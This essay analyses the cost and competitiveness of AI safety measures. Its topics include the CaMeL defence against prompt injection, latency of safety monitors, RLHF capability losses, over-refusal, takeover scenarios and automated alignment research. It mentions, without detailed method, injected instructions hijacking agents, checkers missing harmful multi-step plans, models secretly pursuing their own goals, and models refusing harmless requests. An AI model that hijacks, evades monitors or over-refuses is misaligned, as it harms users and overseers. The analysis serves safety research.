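CaMeL, a defence for AI agents, changes how the agent works and costs much more. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced it to stop instructions hidden in emails or web pages from taking control of an agent. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't take any actions. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks actions that break the security rules.

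On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also typically used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which makes its cost per completed task roughly three times the undefended agent's. Customers can pay for the extra tokens, but paying more doesn't help with tasks that don't suit the design. For example, CaMeL has a model write a program for the task before reading any emails, so it can't handle a request to do whatever an email says.

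CaMeL's extra tokens would probably cost too much for a chatbot that only answers questions, but such a chatbot has little need for CaMeL. The expense could be justified for an agent with access to a company's bank account, where one successful attack might cost more than years of extra tokens. Comparing token costs alone ignores losses from attacks, so it makes an undefended agent look more competitive than it is.

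### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can sometimes reduce the compute needed for each use of a system by training more, or train less by using more compute on each use. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how far several techniques allow this. One is to train a smaller network on more data. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while running the network takes about 2N operations per token. A smaller N reduces the compute needed for every use, and a larger D makes up for some of the lost performance without increasing that compute.

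By one calculation, a developer could cut inference compute to about a fifth by using about 16 times as much training compute. That could be worthwhile for a heavily used model. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than would have made training alone cheapest.

Repeated sampling works in the opposite direction, using more inference to reduce the training needed. When software can easily check the answers, as in some programming problems, Villalobos and Atkinson found that up to a million times as much inference could replace a thousandfold increase in training. When checking is hard, the trade reached its limit at about 28 times as much inference for a tenfold reduction in training. They did this work before reasoning models appeared, but later estimates are similar. Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times as much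 inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many, to reach the same score on a set of difficult science questions.

A developer can use this exchange to offset part of the compute that a safeguard adds. Suppose the model uses 40 units of compute for training and 60 for use, and that cutting the compute per use by 1% requires about 1.5% more training. If a safeguard doubles the compute per use, the total rises from 100 units to 160 with no other change. If the developer instead uses about 61 units to train a smaller model for longer, the total is about 152. For a safeguard that adds only 10% to the compute per use, the total rises to about 106 either way, because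 the original split was already close to the one that minimizes the total. The exchange therefore helps most when the overhead is large, and even then it removes only a small part of it.

Replacing training with more computation at run time also has limits. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs that play the board game Hex, where searching through more possible moves could replace some training. As the programs approached perfect play, they needed both training and search and could no longer trade one for the other. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise reports that the trade is often useful over a few factors of ten, with diminishing returns beyond that.

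Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference. An alignment proposal that rules out such training therefore limits how well a system can do those tasks.

The same article responds to Ord's argument that inference costs will be a lasting burden on developers. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which customers have to pay for every time. Epoch AI agrees that this is expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a model in April 2025 needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy. By December, another model needed about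 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

Falling costs make a safe system affordable for more customers, but they don't close its gap with an unsafe rival, whose costs fall too. A safeguard that doubles the compute per answer will still double it after both systems have become ten times cheaper. At a rate of a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, costs halve in about four or five months, so a safe system that costs twice as much to run would take that long to reach the rival's present price. A 10% overhead corresponds to a delay of about two or three weeks.

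### Delays that money may not remove

A safeguard can also slow a system's responses. Kokotajlo counted speed as part of performance, so by his definitions a slower system is less performance-competitive even if its answers are identical.

The delay a safety measure adds isn't proportional to the extra compute it uses. Generating two answers at the same time doubles the compute, but the user waits only for the slower one. A classifier that checks an answer while the main model writes it may also add little delay. A reviewer model that needs the complete answer before it can start adds its full running time, even if it is small and uses very little compute.

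Delays add up for agents, because each step usually depends on the result of the previous one. If every step needs a two-second check, a 300-step task takes ten minutes longer. With more chips, the developer could run more agents at once, but each agent would still have to wait for its own checks. Splitting the checking model across more chips can make each check faster, until the time needed to exchange results between chips limits any further gain.

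The delay added by a safety checker can grow with the length of an agent's history. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the time before GPT-5.6 begins to answer grows with the square of the input's length, while for two Claude 5 models it grows almost in proportion. If a checker had to reread the whole history at every step, doubling the history would quadruple the wait at that step with a model like GPT-5.6 and roughly double it with one like the Claude models. The developer could let the checker read only recent steps, but it might then miss a harmful plan spread over many steps.

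A company that leaves an agent working overnight may not mind an extra ten minutes. But a voice assistant that pauses for two seconds before every reply would be unpleasant to talk to, and a delayed network defense system might act too late. Developers who accept the monitorability tax by using a smaller model that reasons for longer face the same problem. A developer can reduce these delays by checking only risky actions, or by letting the agent continue while the check runs, if it can undo what it did in the meantime. Neither approach works well when every action is both urgent and hard to reverse.

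## Separating training overhead from capability loss in measurements

Most published estimates of the alignment tax come from testing a model on benchmarks, training it to be safer, then testing it again to see how far its scores fell. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as this drop, measured from the pretrained model. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures it from a reasoning model that hasn't yet had safety training, and counts no tax if the reasoning score stays the same or rises.

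A drop in score shows how much worse the safer model is at certain tasks, but not how much extra training would make up the difference.

### Two measurements of one tax

A full estimate needs both the difference in score when the safe developer and the unsafe rival use the same compute, and the ratio of their compute when they reach the same score, which is the training overhead k. Suppose a safe model scores 78 and its rival scores 80 at equal compute, and the safe model would reach 80 with 1.2 times as much. The safe developer can either accept the lower score or pay for the extra compute, so describing the disadvantage as a 20% overhead plus a two-point loss would count it twice.

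The slope of the safe model's performance curve connects the two numbers. If the model gains b points each time its compute rises tenfold, a shortfall of D points corresponds to

k = 10^(D/b)

In the example, b is about 25. The same two-point gap would mean an overhead of 2.5 on a benchmark where ten times the compute adds 5 points, and an overhead of 100 where it adds 1 point. A small drop in score can therefore take a lot of compute to reverse by scaling up.

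Researchers could get both numbers by training safe and unsafe versions of a model at several compute budgets and plotting score against compute for each. They need several budgets because the difference counts as training overhead only if k stays roughly constant as both systems scale up. The safe model's budget also has to include its safety training, though leaving out a short fine-tuning run makes little difference, since 2% more compute would raise the score by only about 0.2 points in the example. The usual before-and-after experiments therefore come close to comparing scores at equal compute, but they don't measure the compute ratio.

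Measurements also have to hold the level of safety fixed, because a developer can shrink almost any tax by doing less safety training. Canale defines the capability cost of alignment as the capability a model loses when a method brings it to a stated safety target, expressed either as a drop in score or as the training compute equivalent to that drop. Canale found no paper that directly measured how the burden of reaching such a target changes with model size.

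### InstructGPT

The best-known measurements are from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They compared GPT-3 with versions fine-tuned by RLHF at three sizes. RLHF alone lowered the scores on several public benchmarks. The researchers then repaired much of the damage by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RLHF stage, so that the model kept practising next-word prediction while it learned to follow instructions. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt:

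| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF mixed with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixing made little difference to how much people liked the model's answers. A simpler remedy, strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, failed to restore the smallest model's scores even at 100 times the usual strength. The mixing didn't fully restore scores either. Without examples in the prompt, the repaired model was still more than four points behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2.

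These results give very different values of k depending on what the developer is allowed to change. With RLHF alone, the 175-billion-parameter model did no better than the 6-billion-parameter one on SQuADv2 and worse on translation. A developer who kept that recipe and trained a larger network would probably never have caught up with GPT-3. Mixing in pretraining data closed the gap with GPT-3 on SQuADv2, in a fine-tuning run that used about 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. The apparent performance ceiling came from a flaw in the recipe unrelated to what made the model aligned.

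The losses that remained after the repair look more serious when measured in compute than in benchmark points. From 6 billion to 175 billion parameters, the repaired model gained about 4 points on DROP. If that trend continued, the model would have to be about five times larger to recover its last 1.9 points. On translation, it would have to be nearly 30 times larger to recover 3.2 points. These are rough extrapolations from two model sizes, and they use size as a proxy for compute. Improving the recipe further might have recovered the points with much less compute.

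### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested an even simpler alignment method, prompting, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They ran benchmarks on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt required no training, so training compute was exactly equal with and without it.

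On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered scores for models of all sizes. Changing the format of the Lambada questions moved the scores much more than the prompt did, which suggests that small drops on such benchmarks may not mean much. The prompt also used compute every time the model ran. To avoid this, the researchers trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, though people seemed to like the trained model slightly less than the prompted one.

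Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They averaged scores on seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge and common sense. RLHF lowered the small models' scores. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than their raw versions when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did. Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses". A bonus is a negative tax, with k below 1.

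The bonus disappeared when the raw models had examples to follow, so RLHF may mainly have helped the large models understand what a question was asking for, which a good prompt can also do. In a separate programming test, RLHF improved the 52-billion-parameter model, but prompting the original model worked slightly better. Bai and colleagues also warn that their feedback data may have suited large models better than small ones, because they collected it using 52-billion-parameter models.

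The InstructGPT results give reason to doubt that model size alone prevents capability losses. With RLHF alone, SQuADv2 scores fell by about 11 points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 18 for the largest. The training data, methods and benchmarks all differed from Anthropic's, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

### How much safety the loss buys

A single before-and-after comparison can also mislead because the tax changes during training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked a 3-billion-parameter model during RLHF. Its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as its reward rose, but its common-sense scores improved at first and then fell. Someone who stopped early and tested only common sense would have reported a negative tax.

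Lin and colleagues compared several remedies and found that model averaging gave the best trade-off in almost every setting. Model averaging sets each parameter to a weighted average of its values before and after RLHF, which requires no further training. Mixing in pretraining data worked less well on two of three benchmarks, even when the researchers used four times as much of it as RLHF data. They suggest that their sample, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small.

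They then improved the method by using different weights for different layers of the network. This raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B-β, an existing 7-billion-parameter model, from 37.5 to 38.9, and a GPT-4 judge also found the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. So part of the original loss had contributed nothing to alignment. The method still didn't eliminate the tax.

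Studies of reasoning models have found much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained from Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason at length. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. In one version, called DirectRefusal, each response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other version used long chains of thought from the SafeChain dataset. The reasoning scores are averages over two mathematics tests and a science test.

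| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but also worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. It may have taught the model to reason briefly about everything, in which case the reasoning ability might still be there and recoverable with little training. Huang and colleagues didn't test this. The safety training took at most about two GPU-hours, so almost none of the safety tax was training compute.

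The results varied a lot between models. After training on SafeChain, a similar model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only 1 point on the science test, or two questions out of 198, and became only slightly safer. The researchers suspect that SafeChain did less damage here because its examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled the reasoning this one already produced. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before, so its results do not show the trade-off between safety and reasoning that Huang and colleagues describe.

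### Work since 2025

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes later attempts to reduce this damage. Some methods take safety examples from an existing reasoning model, and others freeze the parameters most important for reasoning. The paper also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data can give a better trade-off between safety and reasoning ability, so the short length of DirectRefusal's examples may not be why they were so damaging.

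Papers disagree on whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as inevitable and notes that a slight loss remains even with the remedies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that existing studies measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. That seems the better approach, because the loss that remains under the best remedy so far is only an upper limit on the unavoidable loss.

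An average across tasks can hide large losses on some of them. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on people's preferences eight times, for 180 steps each time. The average drop of 0.55 points on an information-extraction task was too small to count as a detectable loss, but the model lost 3.5 points on writing structured data and 30 points on a routing task. The mean of the three is about 11 points, which doesn't describe any of them well. The losses tended to be larger on tasks whose format was less like that of the preference data. The structured-data score fell even though the training data included 171 examples of tool calling, so relevant examples didn't fully protect a task.

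*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes the strongest claim for a negligible tax, arguing that developers can reduce or eliminate it through their choice of network width, data and architecture. Part of the evidence is that some benchmark scores move in opposite directions as models grow, but move together after the researchers divide them by network width. This is weak evidence because dividing two sets of scores by the same growing number can make them fall together even if the original scores were unrelated. The calculation also compares models of different sizes, whereas measuring the tax requires comparing a safer model with a less safe one.

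Safety data in pretraining requires a different experiment, because there is no finished model to test before the safety measure begins. Researchers have to pretrain two models with the same compute, one with the safety data and one without. *Deep Ignorance* did this for filtering and found almost no capability loss outside the filtered subject. Adding safety data to a fixed budget could reduce capability more, because it displaces other text. If the safety data took up 5% of the budget and taught the model nothing useful for the benchmark, the loss would be about half a point in the example where tenfold compute adds 25 points. The real loss could be smaller, since text about good behaviour also teaches a model about language and people.

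### Which studies held compute fixed

The main studies kept pretraining the same on both sides of the comparison, so differences in pretraining can't explain their results. By contrast, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) compares the safety and general ability of five Portuguese-language models, one of which came from a base model with about 849 times Manacá's pretraining compute. The paper attributes much of the difference in ability to this compute gap, not to the models' alignment methods.

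| Study | What the researchers compared | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* | One model with and without a prompt | 13 million to 52 billion | Equal |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3 and InstructGPT | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Nearly equal; fine-tuning added under 2% at the largest size |
| Bai and colleagues | Raw models and RLHF models | Up to 52 billion | Equal pretraining, then RLHF for one side |
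| Lin and colleagues | An instruction-tuned model before and after RLHF | 3 billion in the main tests | Equal pretraining, then RLHF for one side |
| Huang and colleagues | Reasoning models before and after safety training | 32 billion | Nearly equal; one or two GPU-hours added |
| *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* | Five separately developed models | 0.46 to 2.4 billion | Very unequal |

### Which baseline?

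The choice of baseline can make a tax look like a gain. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B scored 7 points below the reasoning model it came from, but more than 15 points above Qwen-32B-Instruct. Using Qwen as the baseline would give a large negative tax, even though the entire gain came from the reasoning training.

Comparisons with raw pretrained models have the same problem. A raw model is hard to use, so an unsafe rival would usually train it to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the raw model scores 70, the helpful-only model scores 82, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 80. The safe model scores 10 points higher than the raw one, but it still has a capability loss of two points compared with the helpful-only model the rival would sell.

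InstructGPT is close to a helpful-only model. Ouyang and colleagues told the people who labelled its training data to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, and the finished model usually followed harmful instructions. Its alignment tax therefore comes mostly from teaching the model to follow instructions, and an unsafe rival would incur that tax too. It provides little information about the tax from training a model to refuse.

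Bai and colleagues trained some models to be only helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless, but their headline benchmark results compare the second kind with raw models. They measured the conflict between the two goals in the reward models they used for RLHF. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. This suggests that large models can handle the conflict better, but reward models only judge answers, and models that write them might behave differently.

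A poor prompt can also make the baseline look weaker than it is. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with good examples, which an unsafe rival would use.

### Refusals and usability

Standard benchmarks usually consist of questions that no model has a reason to refuse. Suppose a safe model gets 80% of such questions right, but in real use it refuses 5% of legitimate requests of similar difficulty. It would then complete only 76% of those requests. If a rival model also scores 80% and refuses nothing, the benchmark shows no gap between the two, but in real use the safe model completes 4 percentage points fewer requests.

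Some safety tests make this worse by rewarding excessive refusal. Huang and colleagues illustrate their results with a user who asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. They count the question as harmful and a correct answer as a safety failure. Many people would consider it an ordinary question about language and would find a model that refused it less useful but no safer. To detect excessive refusal, researchers need to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and report refusals separately from wrong answers.

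Benchmarks can err in the other direction by missing gains in usability. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that the usability tax on InstructGPT was strongly negative for most purposes, because raw language models aren't trained to help the user. Classification and question answering, which automatic benchmarks often test, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A few points lost on SQuADv2 would matter little to a customer who wanted help with an advertisement. However, the unsafe rival can get most of the same gain from helpfulness training, so it shouldn't count as a benefit of safety.

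### Costs outside the training run

Even a perfect measurement of k would leave out much of the cost of safety work. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, counting software and labour as well as compute. The final fine-tuning runs used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, so most of the money probably went to things other than those runs.

Leike thought that most of this cost didn't depend on the size of the model, and that aligning one ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort. It therefore makes sense to write the total cost of a safe model as

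F + k·T

where F is the fixed cost of the safety work and T is what the rival spends on training. If F is 10 units, it doubles the cost of a model that takes 10 units to train but adds only 1% to one that takes 1,000. A percentage from a small project can't simply carry over to a large one. Leike adds that developers of expensive models may choose to spend more on alignment, so F could still rise with scale.

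Comparing benchmark scores before and after training also does not measure delay, such as the nine months that OpenAI's first alignment pipeline took. A developer without OpenAI's existing data and software would probably face a delay closer to nine months than to the later three.

Some of the work included in F also makes the product better. Suppose a developer spends 10% of a model's budget on human feedback, and a rival would spend 8% to make its model helpful. Only the extra 2% puts the safe developer at a disadvantage. Leike's estimate doesn't separate this extra spending from what a rival would spend anyway, so it probably overstates the extra cost of safety compared with a helpful-only rival.

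Leike's figures are unusual because he worked on alignment inside a leading laboratory, but they describe models that are now several years old. Laboratories generally don't disclose the staff time, failed experiments and compute behind their current safety training. Academic researchers work with smaller open models and small budgets, and often report the result of a single simple method. A laboratory that found a seven-point loss could try other mixtures of data until most of the loss disappeared, then publish only the final scores. Its published tax would be lower than the academic one, but the extra attempts would have added to a development budget that outsiders can't see.

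## Competitive on which tasks and against which rival

We can't tell how competitive a laboratory's system is from its safety budget alone. Training overhead is measured relative to another system, so we have to specify which one. To measure a loss of performance, we also have to specify the task, since the same safety training can barely affect one job and ruin another. Hubinger wrote of "a reasonable lead" and "the use cases for advanced AI" without specifying either.

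### Possible rivals

The most direct comparison is between a model with its safety measures and the same model without them. Money, staff and data are then equal, so any difference comes from the measures. This is the right baseline for measuring k, and shows how much a developer could gain by dropping its own safeguards.

Customers compare a system with the best one they can get elsewhere. Suppose a safe system completes 76% of a customer's jobs and would complete 80% without its safeguards, while another developer's system completes 74%. The safeguards lower the safe system's completion rate by four percentage points, but it is still the better product. If the other system improves to 78%, the safe system's developer could lose the customer because of the safeguards. The other system probably has some safeguards too, which makes it easier to compete with than a system that has none.

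When the rival is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users pay only to run it because somebody else has already paid to train it. A safe developer that has to recover its training costs from customers therefore needs a clear advantage in performance or convenience. Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model to weaken its safety training, so it may become an unsafe rival even if its developer was careful.

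A safe system that takes a long time to build has to compete with the systems that exist when it is finished. If the best score on some task rises from 60 to 80 in a year, a safe system that scores 60 but is finished a year late will be 20 points behind. The developer planned for slower training, but the delay also makes the system less competitive on performance.

People working without AI are often the easiest rival to beat, because even an expensive safe system can cost far less than a salary. They are the right comparison when the unsafe system can't be used, for instance because the law forbids it.

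### Christiano's unaligned benchmark

Paul Christiano's essay *An unaligned benchmark* (2018) describes one unsafe design in detail to serve as the rival. He uses "benchmark" to mean a system that alignment researchers have to compete with, not a set of test questions.

The design has three parts, which developers train together. One predicts what the system will observe after a sequence of actions. Another predicts how highly people would rate that sequence and its results. The third chooses actions and improves by searching through possible futures, roughly as AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game. Christiano thought such a system could outcompete people if its networks were powerful enough. He also thought it would be unsafe, because it would look for plans whose results appear good to the raters, whether or not they are good. It might also behave badly in situations unlike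 its training.

Researchers can identify where a safety measure adds overhead by comparing it with a concrete design. If a developer replaces the ordinary human ratings with judgments from amplification, the overhead is the extra compute for those judgments, divided by the compute the original design would have used. Christiano's 10% target is then a percentage of the original design's compute. Fixing the rival in advance also stops researchers from making a proposal look good by comparing it with a weak system, such as a raw language model with a poor prompt.

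A design on paper has no release date, price or customers, so it can't show whether a safe system would arrive in time or sell. It also goes out of date. Leading developers later pretrained language models and then applied reinforcement learning, and a safety method that added 10% to Christiano's 2018 design might add much more or much less to theirs. He kept several such designs in mind, and anyone using this approach now would need to add newer ones.

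### How the task changes the result

The task affects training competitiveness as well as performance competitiveness. Hubinger expected language imitation to suit cognitive work but not fine motor control, so he thought amplification should be competitive to train as long as most of the economic demand for AGI was for cognitive work. A developer who wanted a household robot would conclude that amplification was not competitive to train.

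General economic work is the broadest standard, and a narrow system seems bound to fail it. Hubinger says this depends on whether truly general systems are feasible and economically necessary. If nobody can build a general system, a collection of narrow systems only has to compete with other narrow systems.

Microscope AI leaves every action to people, so it can be competitive much more easily if the standard is helping them make high-level decisions. Hubinger suggests that it might also help indirectly with jobs it can't do, such as controlling a robot, by giving people the knowledge to build other systems that could do them safely.

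When a company uses an AI system for defence, the rival is whatever the attacker uses. A company that searches its own software for flaws needs a system early enough to repair them before an attack, but that system doesn't have to be cheaper than the attacker's. The company may also manage with a somewhat weaker system because it has access to its own source code. But if a safety measure makes the system refuse all requests to look for security flaws, the company can't use it for this job, even if the measure doesn't make it any worse at ordinary office work.

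### Kokotajlo's three scenarios

In *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, Kokotajlo sketched three futures in which different advantages determine who controls what happens. He meant them as illustrations, not as the most likely outcomes. A useful test case is a project whose system is twice as capable as its rival's and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build.

The project loses in a rapid takeoff, which Kokotajlo calls "FOOM". In this scenario, an AI system that reaches a certain level of performance quickly becomes far more capable and far cheaper within a single laboratory. Whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, so reaching that level first matters more than having the better system.

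In a gradual economic takeover, the same project would probably win. The economy speeds up over several decades, so a delay of 100 days hardly matters. Billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy, and nobody holds most of the power. The AI designs with the best combination of price and performance become the most popular and shape the future.

The final conflict starts from the same economy, but several powerful factions spend almost a decade trying to outmanoeuvre one another through propaganda, alliances and cold warfare. A faction with a better strategy can overtake a richer one, so each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get. The project's system would have a strong advantage here even if it cost twice as much as its rival.

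Hubinger combines cost and date, but the difference between them matters most in a rapid takeoff. An expensive method could succeed if it were quick, because a leading project might attract enormous investment or a government might take it over, whereas a cheap method that took too long would fail. Kokotajlo therefore thought amplification might suit this scenario, although he rated it lower on cost and performance than on date. It only had to be capable enough to start the takeoff, and he believed it was. He thought value learning, with its long delay, would suit a gradual takeover better.

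Even in a rapid takeoff, the earliest design might not win. Kokotajlo later considered a case with only a few major projects, all fairly responsible, that choose to wait for a safer design. How much a project loses by waiting then depends on what the other projects decide to do and how long a lead lasts.

Plenty of time doesn't necessarily favour safe systems either. Many designs would appear over several decades, and Kokotajlo thought small differences in cost and performance would have time to outweigh luck. He suggested hoping for a contest with moderate time pressure, which would leave time for alignment work but not enough for every slight disadvantage to become decisive. The danger would also be smaller if unaligned systems gained little by acting unethically.

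### Impact regularisation

Impact regularisation is an attempt to make an AI system avoid having a large effect on the world. In a simple version, developers train the system to maximise

R − λ·I

where R is the reward for the task, I is a measure of how much the system changes the world, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let λ be 2. Processing an invoice might earn a reward of 1 with an impact of 0.1, for a total of 0.8, so the system does it. Persuading three countries to form an alliance might earn 100 with an impact of 80. The total is −60, so the system would rather do nothing.

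Kokotajlo expected this method to be cheap and fairly quick to develop. He thought it would be competitive on performance in a gradual economic takeover, probably because most jobs in an economy are small. The penalty would still get in the way of larger jobs, such as restructuring an industry. He thought the method would be very uncompetitive in a final conflict, because an adviser to a world leader has to have a large effect to be useful.

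The ordinary economy also continues during a final conflict. A system with this penalty could therefore sell well to businesses while the faction that relied on it for strategy lost. More training wouldn't help, because the system would only get better at avoiding large effects. Developers could lower λ, but they would lose some of the protection.

### When the system doesn't have to compete in a market

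Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that alignment research can tolerate much higher performance taxes than commercial work, where he thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. A system used for alignment research doesn't have to compete for customers, and everyone benefits if researchers share its findings.

In his example, the automated alignment work for a new AI system would cost 1% as much as developing that system, before any tax. A tax of 1,000% means ten times as much extra compute, or eleven times the original amount, so the alignment work costs

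1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

of the new system's development cost. The arithmetic is correct, although the alignment work is only about 10% of the combined bill of 111. Leike adds that even a 100-fold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. With the same starting cost of 1%, it would make the alignment work as expensive as the new system itself. If the work cost 0.1% before tax, the same 100-fold tax would bring it to only 10%.

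The taxes may also compound across generations, because each aligned system does the alignment research for the next. Suppose the first system needs 11 times the normal compute for this research, and that multiple triples with each generation. If the research would always take 1% of development cost without the tax, its actual share rises from 11% to 33% and then 99%.

Compounding matters less if researchers need to find only one solution that works for all later systems, because they then pay the tax only once. If the research would cost $100 million without the tax, a 100-fold tax raises that to $10 billion. The tax prevents the discovery only if nobody can raise the money in time.

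Leike doesn't extend this tolerance to delay. If alignment research falls behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he thinks would be very hard to coordinate. Running ten times as many experiments in parallel might take no longer, but a system that had to reason for eleven times as long could turn a one-month project into an eleven-month one. The extra compute also has to make up for the system's weakness, which it can't do for STEM AI because STEM AI can't do alignment research at all.

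### How capable must an automated researcher be?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working on ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

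However, the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic had also chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems don't have.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents a wider range of problems. The agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small models. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of these problems, and on those the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

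The costs support Leike's argument. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. With a 1,000% tax, the agent would cost $44, still less than a third of the human rate. With a 100-fold tax, it would cost $400, which would make sense only if it achieved more per hour than a person. The $4 covers only the agent's inference, not the chips that train the small models.

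An automated researcher can be somewhat weaker than the system it helps to align, at least when people have already built good tests for the problem. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 fix alignment failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

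Deciding what such test results mean may be the harder part of alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that this requires judgments that people can't reliably check, such as how much they can learn about a stronger model from a test on a weak one. Agents trained to win human approval may then make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

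Extra compute does little to fix these mistakes. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they all rest on the same false assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. Leike's large taxes are therefore easiest to accept for work with measurable results.

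The plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe also depends on a small gap in capability between each generation and the next. A safe system used only for research has no commercial rival, but it has to keep up with the systems it is meant to align. Sonnet 5's success shows that it doesn't have to match them, but a design that fell several generations behind might be unable to do the research, however much was spent on it.

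### One design against several rivals

Imitative amplification does well in some of these comparisons and badly in others. The rows on decision-making and motor control follow Hubinger, and the row on rapid takeoff follows Kokotajlo. The other rows extend the same reasoning and are tentative because none of the 2026 experiments used a system built by amplification.

| Task | Rival | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
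|---|---|---|---|
| General decision-making | An unsafe system of the same generation | Good, if the models can pass their safety inspections | Good, if people can break hard decisions into easier ones |
| Fine motor control | A robot trained by reinforcement learning | Poor, because imitating language is an inefficient way to learn movement | Poor, unless training becomes affordable |
| Routine office work | People without AI | Good, even with a large overhead | Good, because the system is faster and cheaper to use |
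| Fixing measurable alignment failures | The next system, which it has to help align | Good, unless the method causes a long delay | Probably good enough, even if it is somewhat weaker than that system |
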